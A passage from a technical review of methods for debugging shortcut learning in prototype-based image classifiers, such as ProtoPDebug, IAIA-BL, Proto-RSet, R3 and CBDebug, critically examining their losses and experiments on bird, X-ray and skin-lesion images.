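IAIA-BL's prototypes matched the lesion nearly all the time, and the model classified about as well as the black box. Its AUC advantage over ProtoPNet is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Any advantage may also not come from the masks, since Barnett and colleagues also had the head summarise a prototype's activations by the average of the nine highest values instead of the maximum. The gain in precision does depend on the masks, because precision was lower when they set the weight of the penalty to zero.

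They describe activation precision as the proportion of the information used for classification that comes from the relevant region. This description claims too much because, as Carmichael and colleagues pointed out, a feature vector inside the lesion can depend on pixels outside it. The penalty lowers the activation map outside the mask, and activation precision is computed from the same map, so a high score mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty.

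An early experiment on a public set of mammograms suggests that the area around a mass affects the result. The model separated spiculated from other margins with an AUC of 0.64 on tight crops of the mass, and 0.80 when the crops included 100 more pixels on each side. Barnett and colleagues think the tight crops had cut off some of the margin, which is plausible, but the extra pixels could also have contained a shortcut. They propose testing their method on data with known confounders, which would answer this question better than any measurement of the map. *FPN-IAIA-BL*, a successor that works at several image scales, addresses a related weakness of earlier prototype models, which localise features imprecisely and rely on large portions of an image.

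### ProtoPDebug's feedback loop

A mask applies to one image. If a hospital's tag is in the top left corner of one scan and the bottom right of the next, each scan needs its own mask. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore ask people to identify the tag itself, and train the prototypes to stay away from anything that resembles it. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the program finds the training images with the highest activation, five for birds and ten for chest X-rays, and highlights the matching region.
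2. A person looks at each highlighted region and forbids it, marks it as worth remembering, or skips it.
3. The program cuts out the forbidden and valid regions and passes them through the backbone, which turns them into feature vectors.
4. Training continues from the current model, with one extra loss that pushes prototypes away from the forbidden vectors and another that pulls them towards the valid ones.
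5. The person inspects the new prototypes, and the rounds end when there is nothing left to forbid.

In practice, the third step requires the person to extract the selected patches manually and save them, according to the instructions Bontempelli and colleagues published with their code.

A person can forbid a cut-out for one class or for all classes. Snow is reasonable evidence for a class called "winter" but not for telling dogs from wolves, whereas a scanner artefact is not evidence for any class. A person who knows where the model will be used can therefore keep water as evidence for one bird class and forbid it for another.

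Cutting out a patch can also change its feature vector. In the original photograph, the vector for a patch of sea can include information about the bird beside it. When the backbone processes the cut-out alone, that information is missing, so the vector may be somewhat different. Training then pushes the prototypes away from the cut-out's vector, even though they matched the original one.

### The forgetting and remembering losses

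For C classes, the forgetting loss is

L_for = (1/C) Σ_y max act(p, f), over prototypes p and forbidden vectors f of class y

and act is ProtoPNet's activation, log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε). The loss finds the prototype in each class that is closest to something forbidden and penalises its activation. If that prototype moves away, the next closest one takes its place in the loss.

Suppose a prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from the vector of a forbidden coloured square. Its activation is log(1.1 / 0.1) = 2.40. If training moves the prototype to a squared distance of 1, the activation falls to log(2 / 1) = 0.69. Bontempelli and colleagues multiply the forgetting loss by 100 in their bird experiments, so with five classes this move lowers the total loss by about 34. By comparison, a classifier that gives five classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of only 1.6. The forgetting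 loss is therefore very strong near a forbidden vector but weakens quickly with distance, pushing the prototype about six times as hard at a squared distance of 0.1 as at 1.

One piece of feedback therefore generalises only to images in which the shortcut has nearly the same feature vector, such as an identical coloured square in another corner. Calm blue sea and grey waves may have quite different vectors, so forbidding one might do little to stop the model from using the other.

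The remembering loss has the opposite purpose:

L_rem = −(1/C) Σ_y min act(p, g), over prototypes p and valid vectors g of class y

The loss raises the lowest activation between any prototype of the class and any valid example. As written, it favors two identical prototypes midway between two parts over a good prototype for each part when the valid examples show different parts. For example, if a class has one prototype exactly on a valid head vector and another exactly on a valid wing vector, with a squared distance of 2 between them, the lowest activation is that of the head prototype on the wing, log(3 / 2) = 0.41. If both prototypes move to the midpoint, each has a squared distance of 0.5 from both examples, and the lowest activation rises to log(1.5 / 0.5) = 1.10. Bontempelli and colleagues give the loss a small weight of 0.01, which probably limits this effect.

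The procedure minimises ProtoPNet's loss plus the two new terms. Although it is presented as a search for the smallest change to the model that is consistent with the feedback, nothing in this loss measures how far the model has changed. Only the remembering loss explicitly protects what was already good.

The forgetting loss could also affect a prototype that nobody has flagged. In the earlier two-number example, the gull prototype at (1, 1) responds to a wing and water together, and a person who sees the wing will not flag it. But if another prototype shows open water, the person may forbid that patch, whose vector is (0, 1). The gull prototype's activation on the patch is 0.69, and moving the prototype to (1, 0), a wing without water, would lower this to 0.41. The forgetting loss therefore pushes the gull prototype to drop its water component. The clustering and classification losses oppose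 this change because every gull in the training photographs is over water, so how far the prototype moves depends on the loss weights. None of the experiments tested this case directly.

### Coloured squares on five bird species

The first experiment compares ProtoPDebug with masks on a planted shortcut. For three of five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues added a coloured square at a random position in every training image, using a different colour for each species. The test images had no squares, so a model that relied on the squares' colour would fail on them. They used a pretrained VGG-16 backbone and two prototypes per class, and repeated each run at least 15 times.

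ProtoPDebug received one example of each square, three in all, before training. IAIA-BL received either three masks or masks on 5, 20 or 100 percent of the training images. All the methods scored nearly perfectly on the training images, so only their test scores distinguished them. With three masks, IAIA-BL did no better than an ordinary ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with a mask on every training image, it scored lower than a ProtoPNet trained on images without the squares. ProtoPDebug matched that ProtoPNet with its three examples.

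Bontempelli and colleagues argue that masks are less effective because each one applies to a single image. This explains why three masks were not enough, but not why IAIA-BL fell short with a mask on every training image. The penalty's weight may be part of the reason. Bontempelli and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 100, got inconsistent results, and chose 0.001 because it gave the best test scores, which if anything favours IAIA-BL. Barnett and colleagues found that even raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.002 hurt classification on mammograms. A mask penalty acts on whole activation maps, so a weight large enough to remove a square may also suppress useful matches, whereas the forgetting loss acts only near the forbidden vector.

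The planted squares suit ProtoPDebug particularly well because each has one colour and one shape, appears in every training image of its class, and has nothing to do with the bird. The experimenters also knew in advance what to forbid. Even so, ProtoPDebug occasionally produced a prototype for water, which was not on the forbidden list.

### Natural backgrounds and lay raters

For the second experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for species whose natural backgrounds mislead the model. They pasted test birds onto the backgrounds of other species and compared two ProtoPNets, one trained on the birds alone and one on birds with their backgrounds. From the 200 species they kept the 20 with the largest difference in results between the two models, retrained both models on these, and chose the five with the largest difference for debugging. Although the images were cropped to the bird,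 the narrow strip of background that remained was enough to mislead the model.

In each round, a new group of ten laypeople recruited online gave the feedback. They saw highlighted patches and decided whether each one covered part of the bird or only the background. If at least 80 percent chose background, the patch became forbidden. A prototype passed when the patch from the image that activated it most strongly was not flagged.

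| Round | Patches shown | Judged to be on the bird | Judged to be background | Raters divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 73 | 19 | 5 |
| Second | 74 | 63 | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 78 | 73 | 3 | 2 |

Raters took an average of 6 seconds per judgement and agreed 96 percent of the time. A bonus for agreeing with the others may have raised that figure a little, but raters only had to make the easiest kind of judgement, whether a patch lies on the bird. The program also left out patches smaller than 200 pixels, about 14 by 14, because people could miss them. That makes sense for branches and sky, but in a medical dataset it could keep raters from seeing a small tag.

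At 6 seconds per patch, ten raters who each judge 249 patches spend about four hours in total on ten prototypes. At the same rate, one rater would need about 83 hours for the 2,000 prototypes in Chen and colleagues' bird model. This feedback takes much less time than tracing outlines, but the time is not negligible for a large head. Relying on strangers is also a security risk, because someone could deliberately forbid beaks and wings, so Bontempelli and colleagues recommend restricting access to trusted annotators.

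Before any feedback, the model had learned prototypes for branches in two of the five species and for sky in a third. After the first correction, it mostly avoided these, but a prototype for the black-footed albatross now showed the sea. The raters flagged it, and after the second correction every prototype passed. The sea was a new shortcut rather than a relapse into a corrected one, but the problem for the user is much the same. The training photographs still contain everything that predicts the label, so when the model can no longer use one background, it can learn to use another.

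The next table shows the results for the five species. F1 combines the share of a species' images that the model classifies correctly with the share of its predictions of that species that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The activation precision figures are for each species' two prototypes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
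| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |

On average, F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and activation precision over all ten prototypes rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Bontempelli and colleagues report the starting precision as 0.68, but that is the average for only the first prototype of each species.

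These values are also not comparable with those for mammograms, because Bontempelli and colleagues changed the measure to weight each pixel by its activation instead of just counting pixels. If 60 of the top 100 pixels lie on the bird with an activation of 5 and the other 40 lie on the background with an activation of 1, the original precision is 0.60 and the weighted precision is 300 / 340, or 0.88.

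The seaside sparrow's prototypes moved almost entirely onto the bird, but the model barely improved at recognising the species. The new prototypes may match parts that don't distinguish the species, or their vectors may still carry information about the background. In either case, a person looking at the activation maps would have considered the repair a success.

After debugging, the two prototypes of each species have the same precision or differ by 0.01. This could be a coincidence, but the prototypes may also have become near duplicates. ProtoPNet has no loss that keeps the prototypes of a class apart, as Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge. If the prototypes are duplicates, the model relies on a single visual feature for each species and has little other evidence to use when a bird turns its head and hides that feature.

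The improvement probably looks somewhat larger than it is, because Bontempelli and colleagues chose species on which one training run had gone unusually badly. Such species tend to do better in the next run even without feedback. The test set has only about 28 images per species, so a gain of 0.05 may reflect one or two photographs. The two gains of 0.26 are harder to dismiss. The paper doesn't report results for the other 15 species, so the feedback could have helped or harmed them.

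### COVID-19 X-rays

In the third experiment, the model had to distinguish chest X-rays of people with COVID-19 from X-rays showing no disease. The 250 positive and 7,390 negative training images came from two collections. One dates from 2017, before COVID-19, so every positive image must have come from the other. Any difference between the collections, such as how the images were scanned or compressed, therefore predicted the diagnosis. The test images came from two further collections, so they realistically test whether the model works on images from elsewhere.

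Bontempelli and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, without a radiologist. They forbade only obvious confounders, meaning regions outside the body or on the arms and elbows. The model had two prototypes for each diagnosis, but only one ever had an activation above zero, so its decisions relied on a single prototype per diagnosis.

Over four rounds, the first without feedback, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The remembering loss contributed much of this gain. When the researchers repeated the last two rounds without it, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. This fits their explanation that the loss is needed when confounders are everywhere. If an X-ray has many irrelevant regions, prototypes that are forbidden from matching some of them can still match others, and examples of good regions guide the prototypes toward relevant ones.

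F1 doubles from 0.26 to 0.54, but both values are low. The paper doesn't specify how it averages F1. If it takes the mean of the two classes, a classifier that labeled all 1,744 test images COVID-positive would score 0.26, the same as the original model. This reading also fits the report that the original model predicted COVID-19 far too often. On the same assumption, a classifier that always answered "negative" would score 0.40, and one that flipped a coin would score about 0.49. Debugging would therefore have raised the model from well below random guessing to slightly above it.

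As Bontempelli and colleagues suggest, a more expert rater might have improved on this by indicating which parts of the lungs matter. But even an expert could not have forbidden the compression or scanner noise of one collection, because no cut-out would show it separately from the lungs. Comparison with a model trained for three more rounds without feedback would help show how much of the improvement comes from the corrections.

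### What the repair costs the explanation

Bontempelli and colleagues switched off the projection of prototypes onto real training patches in all three experiments. They had noticed that projection pulled prototypes towards the shortcut on data with strong shortcuts. They explain that leaving it on would have made the ordinary ProtoPNet look worse and the comparison less fair.

The problem arises because the forgetting loss moves the prototypes but leaves the forbidden patches in the training images. The researchers also froze the backbone's pretrained layers, so these layers still encode the shortcut (a later section considers what that means for inherited features). Suppose a prototype starts on a patch of sea and the forgetting loss moves it to a squared distance of 1 from that patch, while the nearest patch of the bird is at 1.2. Projection then returns the prototype to the sea patch,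 because that patch is the nearest. Its activation on the sea jumps from 0.69 to the maximum, which is 18.4 with the value of ε that the forgetting loss uses.

Without projection, a prototype is a free vector that need not match any image, and the patches people see are only the ones closest to it. These patches are still useful evidence, much like those that illustrate PIP-Net's prototypes, but the "that" in "this looks like that" no longer refers to a particular training example. For example, a prototype can lie between wings and water but slightly closer to wings, so that every patch shown is a wing even though the prototype is also similar to water.

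This also removes a safeguard that Bontempelli and colleagues rely on. They note that debugging becomes difficult if people can't understand what the prototypes represent, but say that ProtoPNet already addresses this through projection. Their experiments therefore show that the feedback works in a model without projection, but not whether it works in ProtoPNet as Chen and colleagues designed it.

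One possible compromise is to project prototypes only onto patches that raters have not forbidden. Barnett and colleagues tested a related approach on mammograms, using a version of IAIA-BL that takes its prototypes only from the finely annotated images. Its AUC was slightly higher, at 0.965 compared with 0.955 before pruning, but more than half of its 15 prototypes were duplicates. For birds, the list of forbidden patches would have to cover the backgrounds reasonably well, because a prototype could otherwise be projected onto a patch of sea that no rater had seen.

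### Both kinds of feedback on skin images

Correia, Bissoto and colleagues tested a mask loss and a remembering loss with projection switched on in *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision* (2024). They trained ProtoPNets on ISIC images to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles, using five backbones pretrained on ImageNet and nine prototypes per class. They tested the models on two smaller datasets from other hospitals, PH² and Derm7pt.

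The masks took much less work to make than those of Barnett and colleagues. An existing segmentation network drew 86 percent of them, and the rest came with the dataset. For the remembering loss, a person without medical training picked 25 good patches per class from earlier models, looking for patches inside the lesion or on its border. The table shows balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles, averaged over the five backbones.

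| Test images | Black box | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet with masks | ProtoPNet with remembering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, validation | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| PH² | 74.4 | 76.9 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| Derm7pt | 72.3 | 72.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 |

On average, the masks helped more on the two datasets from other hospitals than on ISIC, as one would expect if they had removed a shortcut. But the effect depended on the backbone. With ResNet-50, accuracy on PH² rose from 77.2 to 86.3 percent. With EfficientNet, the share of melanomas that the model recognised on Derm7pt fell from 69.4 to 50.8 percent.

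The remembering loss lowered accuracy on PH² with all five backbones and on each of the other two datasets with four of the five. In the examples that Correia and colleagues show, many prototypes showed black image edges and corners without feedback, whereas with feedback the prototypes lay inside the lesion. As with the seaside sparrow, the prototypes looked better but classification did not improve. This may have happened because the edges also predicted the diagnosis at the new hospitals, or because the 25 examples narrowed what the prototypes could learn.

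The results from Correia and colleagues suggest that pulling prototypes towards good examples doesn't reliably help without something that pushes them away from bad ones. They don't refute ProtoPDebug, because the study left out the forgetting loss and the rounds of inspection. Its remembering loss also differs from the published formula, since it adds up the activations of all prototypes in a class instead of raising the lowest one. Correia and colleagues say this follows ProtoPDebug's code. This version avoids the preference for compromises between a head and a wing, because a perfect match with one example outweighs two mediocre matches. They also tried fewer settings for the remembering loss than for the masks.

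The forgetting loss also left some shortcuts in another group's test. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* reports a test in which ProtoPDebug received feedback from a user who had found all the known confounded prototypes. Afterwards, 21 of its prototypes (6.3 percent) were still confounded, compared with 7 for the method the paper proposes.

### Later methods that use people's judgements

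To get more out of each judgement, the later paper *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) asks people to rate how well a prototype matches an image, and trains a second model to predict the ratings. On bird images, this reward model ranked matches as people did 90.1 percent of the time. The method then adjusts or replaces prototypes to raise their predicted rating and retrains the classifier to recover its accuracy. Nobody has to inspect every new round, which would reduce the 83 hours of rating estimated above. But the reward model learns from what people can see in a patch, so it would probably miss the mixed prototypes that people miss.

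*Personalized Interpretability* splits a PIP-Net prototype that matches two concepts, such as a beak in some images and a branch in others. The method makes two copies of the prototype with identical weights, then trains one on patches that the user assigned to the first concept and the other on patches assigned to the second. It also trains both copies to stay inactive on patches that show neither concept. The rest of the network stays frozen during this training. Afterwards, the method resets the classifier's weights for the two copies and trains them for one epoch, so that each copy can contribute differently to the classification. The paper does not aim to remove shortcuts, but if the branch were one, a person could disable its prototype and keep the one for the beak. ProtoPDebug would instead have to push the original prototype away from the branch while keeping it close to the beak.

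*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies expert feedback to a related type of classifier, which predicts from a list of named concepts instead of image patches. It evaluates the repair on datasets with known spurious correlations, using accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, which for birds might be gulls photographed on land. This is a stricter test than activation precision or average F1, because a model that still depends on water would fail on those gulls even if its prototypes were well placed.

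## Removing prototypes or choosing another head

The simplest way to correct a flagged prototype is to set its weights in the final sum to zero, as Nauta and colleagues did with PIP-Net's colour charts. A researcher can then refit the remaining weights on the training images, so that the other prototypes make up for the missing one. The backbone and the prototypes don't change, so this is much faster than ProtoPDebug's rounds of training. Whether the correction works depends on what the other prototypes have learned.

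### When the remaining prototypes are no use

Bontempelli and colleagues illustrated two ways this repair can fail, using the bird photographs with coloured squares. In one, both of a species' prototypes in their ordinary ProtoPNet had learned the same square, so deleting them would leave the species with no prototype of its own.

To see what happens when only some prototypes are confounded, they added a loss meant to keep the prototypes of a class apart. One prototype then matched the square, while the other matched something neither interpretable nor useful. As with the emergency view in PIP-Net's hip X-rays, the model had little to gain from learning anything better than the shortcut.

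The comparison gives only example activation maps, with no accuracy figures. The conditions were also unusually hard, because each class had only two prototypes and every training image of the affected species contained a square. A model may have more good prototypes to fall back on if its head is larger or if some of its training images lack the shortcut, as with PIP-Net's skin images.

Retraining the remaining prototypes could improve them, but Bontempelli and colleagues consider this fragile because nothing stops a prototype from learning the square again.

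### Proto-RSet and its set of good heads

Refitting the weights produces only one new head. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* introduces Proto-RSet, which describes a set of good heads in advance and lets a person narrow it down. A Rashomon set contains all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one for a given problem. Computing this set for an entire neural network is infeasible, so Proto-RSet fixes the backbone and prototypes and varies only the weights of the final sum.

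Each training image is then just a list of activations, and finding the weights is a logistic regression. The loss L(w), which is cross-entropy plus a small penalty on large weights, has a single minimum at some weights w*. A head belongs to the set if its loss is no higher than a threshold θ, normally 1.1 times the minimum. Near w*, a second-order expansion approximates the loss:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

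H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at the minimum is zero. The condition L(w) ≤ θ becomes

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w*))

This is an ellipsoid centred on w*. It is long in directions where the weights can change a lot without affecting the loss. For example, when two prototypes respond to the same part of the bird, weight can shift from one to the other.

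With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, there are 400,000 weights, so H has 160 billion entries. The researchers put its size at 5.12 terabytes, although at four bytes per entry it would be 0.64 terabytes. They shrink H by letting each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and reduces H to about 16 megabytes.

Removing prototype j means requiring wⱼ = 0, and the weights that satisfy this form a hyperplane. Where the hyperplane cuts through the ellipsoid, the result is another ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the user can go on to remove the next prototype in the same way. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, the program warns the user that no head in the set can do without that prototype. From the ellipsoid formula, the smallest increase in loss that removes prototype j is

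(w*ⱼ)² / (2 (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

where (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. This entry is large when other prototypes can compensate. Removal is possible if the increase is no more than θ − L(w*).

### An example with two weights

Suppose a gull class has one prototype for the bill and one for water, both with a weight of 1 in the best head. The minimum loss is 0.20, so θ is 0.22 and the loss may rise by 0.02. If the bill's weight changes by a and the water's weight by b, let the loss rise by

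0.03a² + 0.06ab + 0.06b²

The middle term is negative when one weight goes up and the other goes down, so the prototypes can partly replace each other.

| Edit | Bill weight | Water weight | Rise in loss | Within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bill, change nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | no |
| Remove the bill, adjust the water | 0 | 1.5 | 0.015 | yes |
| Remove the water, change nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0.060 | no |
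| Remove the water, adjust the bill | 2 | 0 | 0.030 | no |

Proto-RSet would let the user remove the bill prototype but not the water prototype. In both cases, adjusting the other weight halves the rise in loss compared with only setting the removed prototype's weight to zero. The adjustments can be just as large in real models. When the researchers removed one least auklet prototype from a bird model, the weight of another rose from 5.014 to 9.029.

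The adjustment can also undermine the repair. If the bill prototype responds partly to the water around the bird, doubling its weight doubles the water's influence through that prototype. Proto-RSet cannot correct this because it does not change the prototypes.

### Removing prototypes at random

The researchers tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs with six backbones each, 18 settings in all. In each setting, they spent 72 GPU hours finding a good ProtoPNet, then computed the set of heads in less than 20 minutes.

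From each model they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another, and compared Proto-RSet with four alternatives:

- setting the weights to zero
- setting them to zero and refitting the last layer with a penalty on the removed weights
- deleting the prototypes and refitting all the other weights
- ProtoPDebug, which they ran only for 25, 75 and 100 removals because it was slow

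Proto-RSet maintained or slightly improved test accuracy in all 18 settings and needed at most a few seconds per removal. In the main text, the only alternative that didn't lose accuracy is deleting prototypes and refitting, but in a figure caption it is refitting with a penalty. Either way, one of these ordinary refits matched Proto-RSet on accuracy. The penalty only discourages the use of removed prototypes, and some of them regained weight. Proto-RSet's main advantages are therefore its speed and its warning when a removal would hurt accuracy.

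This experiment is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the removed prototypes were chosen at random and nobody had planted a shortcut in the data. The bird models had 8 to 16 prototypes per species, or at least 1,600 in total, so removing 100 took away at most about 6 percent. Most species would still have had plenty of good prototypes.

### Laypeople removing coloured squares

For a more relevant test, the researchers added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The square was a fifth of the image's width and height and appeared at a random position. Of the ProtoPNets trained on these photographs, they picked the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, which they took as a sign that it relied on the squares.

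They then asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished, either for finding at most two of the 27 clearly confounded prototypes or for removing more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. On average, the remaining 31 took 33.6 minutes and removed 80.8 prototypes. The researchers also applied the other methods to each participant's list of removals.

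| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in validation accuracy, points (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights set to zero, last layer refitted with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet used about a forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time, even though Proto-RSet's total covers all of a participant's edits and ProtoPDebug's covers only one training run. ProtoPDebug did slightly better on average, but its results varied so much that some models became far worse. Refitting with a penalty again came very close to Proto-RSet in accuracy.

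The participants removed three times as many prototypes as the 27 that the researchers considered clearly confounded. Some of the other prototypes they removed may have responded partly to squares. But participants could also delete a good prototype of a bird's wing without having their submission rejected, as long as its photograph contained a square. This may explain some of the 6.4 points that models lost when the weights were simply set to zero.

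The validation photographs contained no squares, so a model that had learned to rely more on the birds should have become more accurate. With Proto-RSet, accuracy fell slightly on average. The nearly unchanged accuracy also does not show that the squares had lost their influence, because the photographs had no squares to mislead the model. A more informative test would have intervened on the squares, for example by pasting the square of one species into photographs of another and comparing the predictions before and after the repair.

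Proto-RSet guarantees that a removed prototype keeps a weight of zero. In the earlier comparison with ProtoPDebug, seven confounded prototypes remained in Proto-RSet's model because the participant had not removed them. ProtoPDebug's prototypes continue to change during training, so even complete feedback doesn't ensure that they all move away from the squares.

### A guarantee about training loss

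Proto-RSet also guarantees that the new head performs nearly as well as the best one, but only on the training images. If these contain the shortcut, a head that ignores it may have too high a loss to be in the set. In the two-weight example, the program would find no head in the set that doesn't use the water prototype, although a head without it might recognise gulls inland better.

The margin is also narrowest when the shortcut is strongest, because θ is expressed as a multiple of the lowest loss. If a shortcut predicts the training labels almost perfectly and the lowest loss is 0.02, a θ of 1.1 allows a loss of at most 0.022. A head that relies on the birds could easily have a higher loss than that and still be the best choice for new photographs.

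The researchers raised the threshold to 1.2 times the lowest loss for the coloured squares, because the training loss was a less accurate sign of performance there. In the example, this would increase the margin from 0.02 to 0.04 and allow the water to be removed, which adds 0.03 to the loss. But the training images aren't enough to determine how far to raise the threshold. That requires images without the shortcut or an independent reason to believe that the feature is illegitimate.

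Their skin-cancer model shows that Proto-RSet's warning can be ambiguous. The researchers trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone on HAM10000, a dataset of skin-lesion images in seven categories. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either lay off the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these left 12 and raised test accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. The tenth seemed to be confounded, but Proto-RSet produced a warning that it could not be removed. When the researchers removed all 10, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent.

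The researchers present this as an unreasonable edit that the program correctly identified. The program did warn them about a large loss of accuracy on this dataset, but removing a strong shortcut would produce the same warning, and the same loss if the shortcut was also present in the test images. The researchers made these edits without a dermatologist, so the prototype could have been medically useful despite its appearance. Images from another hospital might have helped them tell whether it was a shortcut.

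### Adding new candidates

When a removal is impossible, Proto-RSet can draw more prototypes from the training data. It takes the feature vector of a random region in a random training image and repeats this until it has the desired number of candidates. It then recalculates the set of heads and reapplies all earlier removals.

For the skin model, the researchers drew 25 candidates and rejected nine that mainly showed background. They could then remove all 10 original prototypes they had objected to. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same test accuracy as the original, 70.4 percent, so the prototype that had seemed essential could be replaced.

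This partly answers the objection that the remaining prototypes may be useless, because the head no longer depends on the prototypes that training happened to produce. It also helps when every prototype of a class has learned the same shortcut. But the new candidates come from the same backbone and images, and the training loss still determines their weights. A candidate on the lesion may therefore receive a large weight because it also carries information about the background.

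### Turning ratings into better prototypes

*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* describes R3, a method that trains a reward model on people's ratings and chooses new prototypes less randomly.

Raters scored activation maps on bird photographs from 1 to 5. The score depended on how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, with an optional point added or subtracted for how characteristic the body part was. The researchers averaged six ratings for each of 700 maps and used 500 of the maps for training. Comparing these with one another gave 49,000 pairs in which one map had a clearly higher rating. The reward model learns a score r for each map such that

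P(map A has the higher rating) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The first correction, reweighing, applies to prototypes with a fairly low average reward. It moves a prototype p to increase

Σᵢ r(xᵢ, p) / (100 · ‖zᵢ − p‖² + 1)

over the training images xᵢ of its class, where zᵢ is the region closest to the prototype. Suppose a prototype matches a bird's head with a reward of 0.8 in one photograph and a branch with a reward of 0.2 in another, at equal distances. The head then pulls on the prototype four times as strongly as the branch. If the prototype matches branches in every photograph, there is no head to pull it, and reweighing achieves little.

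Reselection deals with such cases by replacing a prototype that has a very low average reward, or that duplicates another, with a random patch from a photograph of the same species. It keeps trying patches until one has a high enough average reward. In the models with ten prototypes per species, reselection replaced 276 to 384 of the 2,000 prototypes, and reweighing adjusted 598 to 749 (the two groups may overlap). Finally, the researchers retrained the model with ProtoPNet's original loss. The table gives percentages.

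| Backbone (prototypes per species) | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new prototypes | Accuracy, retrained | Activation precision, original | Activation precision, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (5) | 76.3 | 62.8 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| VGG-19 (10) | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 (10) | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
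| DenseNet-121 (10) | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 (10) | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

Changing the prototypes alone lowered accuracy by 14 to 27 points, because the weights and the backbone were still fitted to the old ones. Retraining restored the accuracy and, except with DenseNet-161, raised it slightly above the original. Activation precision stayed high, so the prototypes did not return to the background.

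The small gains in accuracy may come from better prototypes or from the additional training. The results don't include a model that received the same training without the reward. They also don't show that R3 removes a shortcut, since the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had similar backgrounds.

The reward model needs enough ratings, because a poor one can lower accuracy. The combined predictions of all six original models were 82.9 percent accurate. After R3, the combined accuracy fell to 77.7 percent with 100 ratings, but rose to 83.1 percent with 300 and 84.4 percent with 500. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings ignore whether a prototype matches different body parts in different photographs. People may also penalise useful features that look strange to them.

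### Splitting a prototype instead of removing it

If a prototype matches a shortcut in some images and a useful part in others, a user could instead split it with the method in *Personalized Interpretability*. The method finds prototypes to split by checking whether the feature vectors of a prototype's patches form separate clusters.

In the user study, 54 people examined prototypes from PIP-Net models for birds, cars, and cats and dogs. On the bird images, they judged 91.7 percent of the selected prototypes to be inconsistent and 88.3 percent of the splits to be an improvement. Automatically splitting ten prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3 percent. But on a synthetic bird dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

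Splitting a prototype may not fully separate the features it matches. In one of the synthetic examples, a prototype matched some patches with a red wing and a leg, and others with only a leg. After the split, one prototype matched the leg and the other matched the wing and leg together. If the wing were a shortcut, removing the second prototype would also discard some evidence from the leg.

### Retraining without relearning the shortcut

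The later work *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* provides evidence that a shortcut can return after removal. In one experiment, a classifier with named concepts learned to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The original model relied on concepts such as "beach", "sea" and "forest". After users removed background concepts and the researchers refitted the last layer, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among the most important concepts.

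The proposed remedy, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the removed concepts no longer predict the label. It uses their activations to estimate how much of the shortcut each image contains. It then makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels at random, and trains a small classifier to distinguish the copy from the original. If this classifier gives an image's combination of activations and label a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image receives the weight

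u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose the data contain 45 waterbirds over water, 5 waterbirds over land, 45 landbirds over land and 5 landbirds over water. Shuffling would give about 25 of each combination. A waterbird over water therefore gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and a waterbird over land gets 25/5, or 5. With these weights, the background no longer helps predict the label.

Weighting can't help if there are no waterbirds over land, and training becomes unstable if there are only a few. CBDebug therefore also pastes patches from removed prototypes into images with low weights. For example, it might put bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird at sea and keep the label "waterbird".

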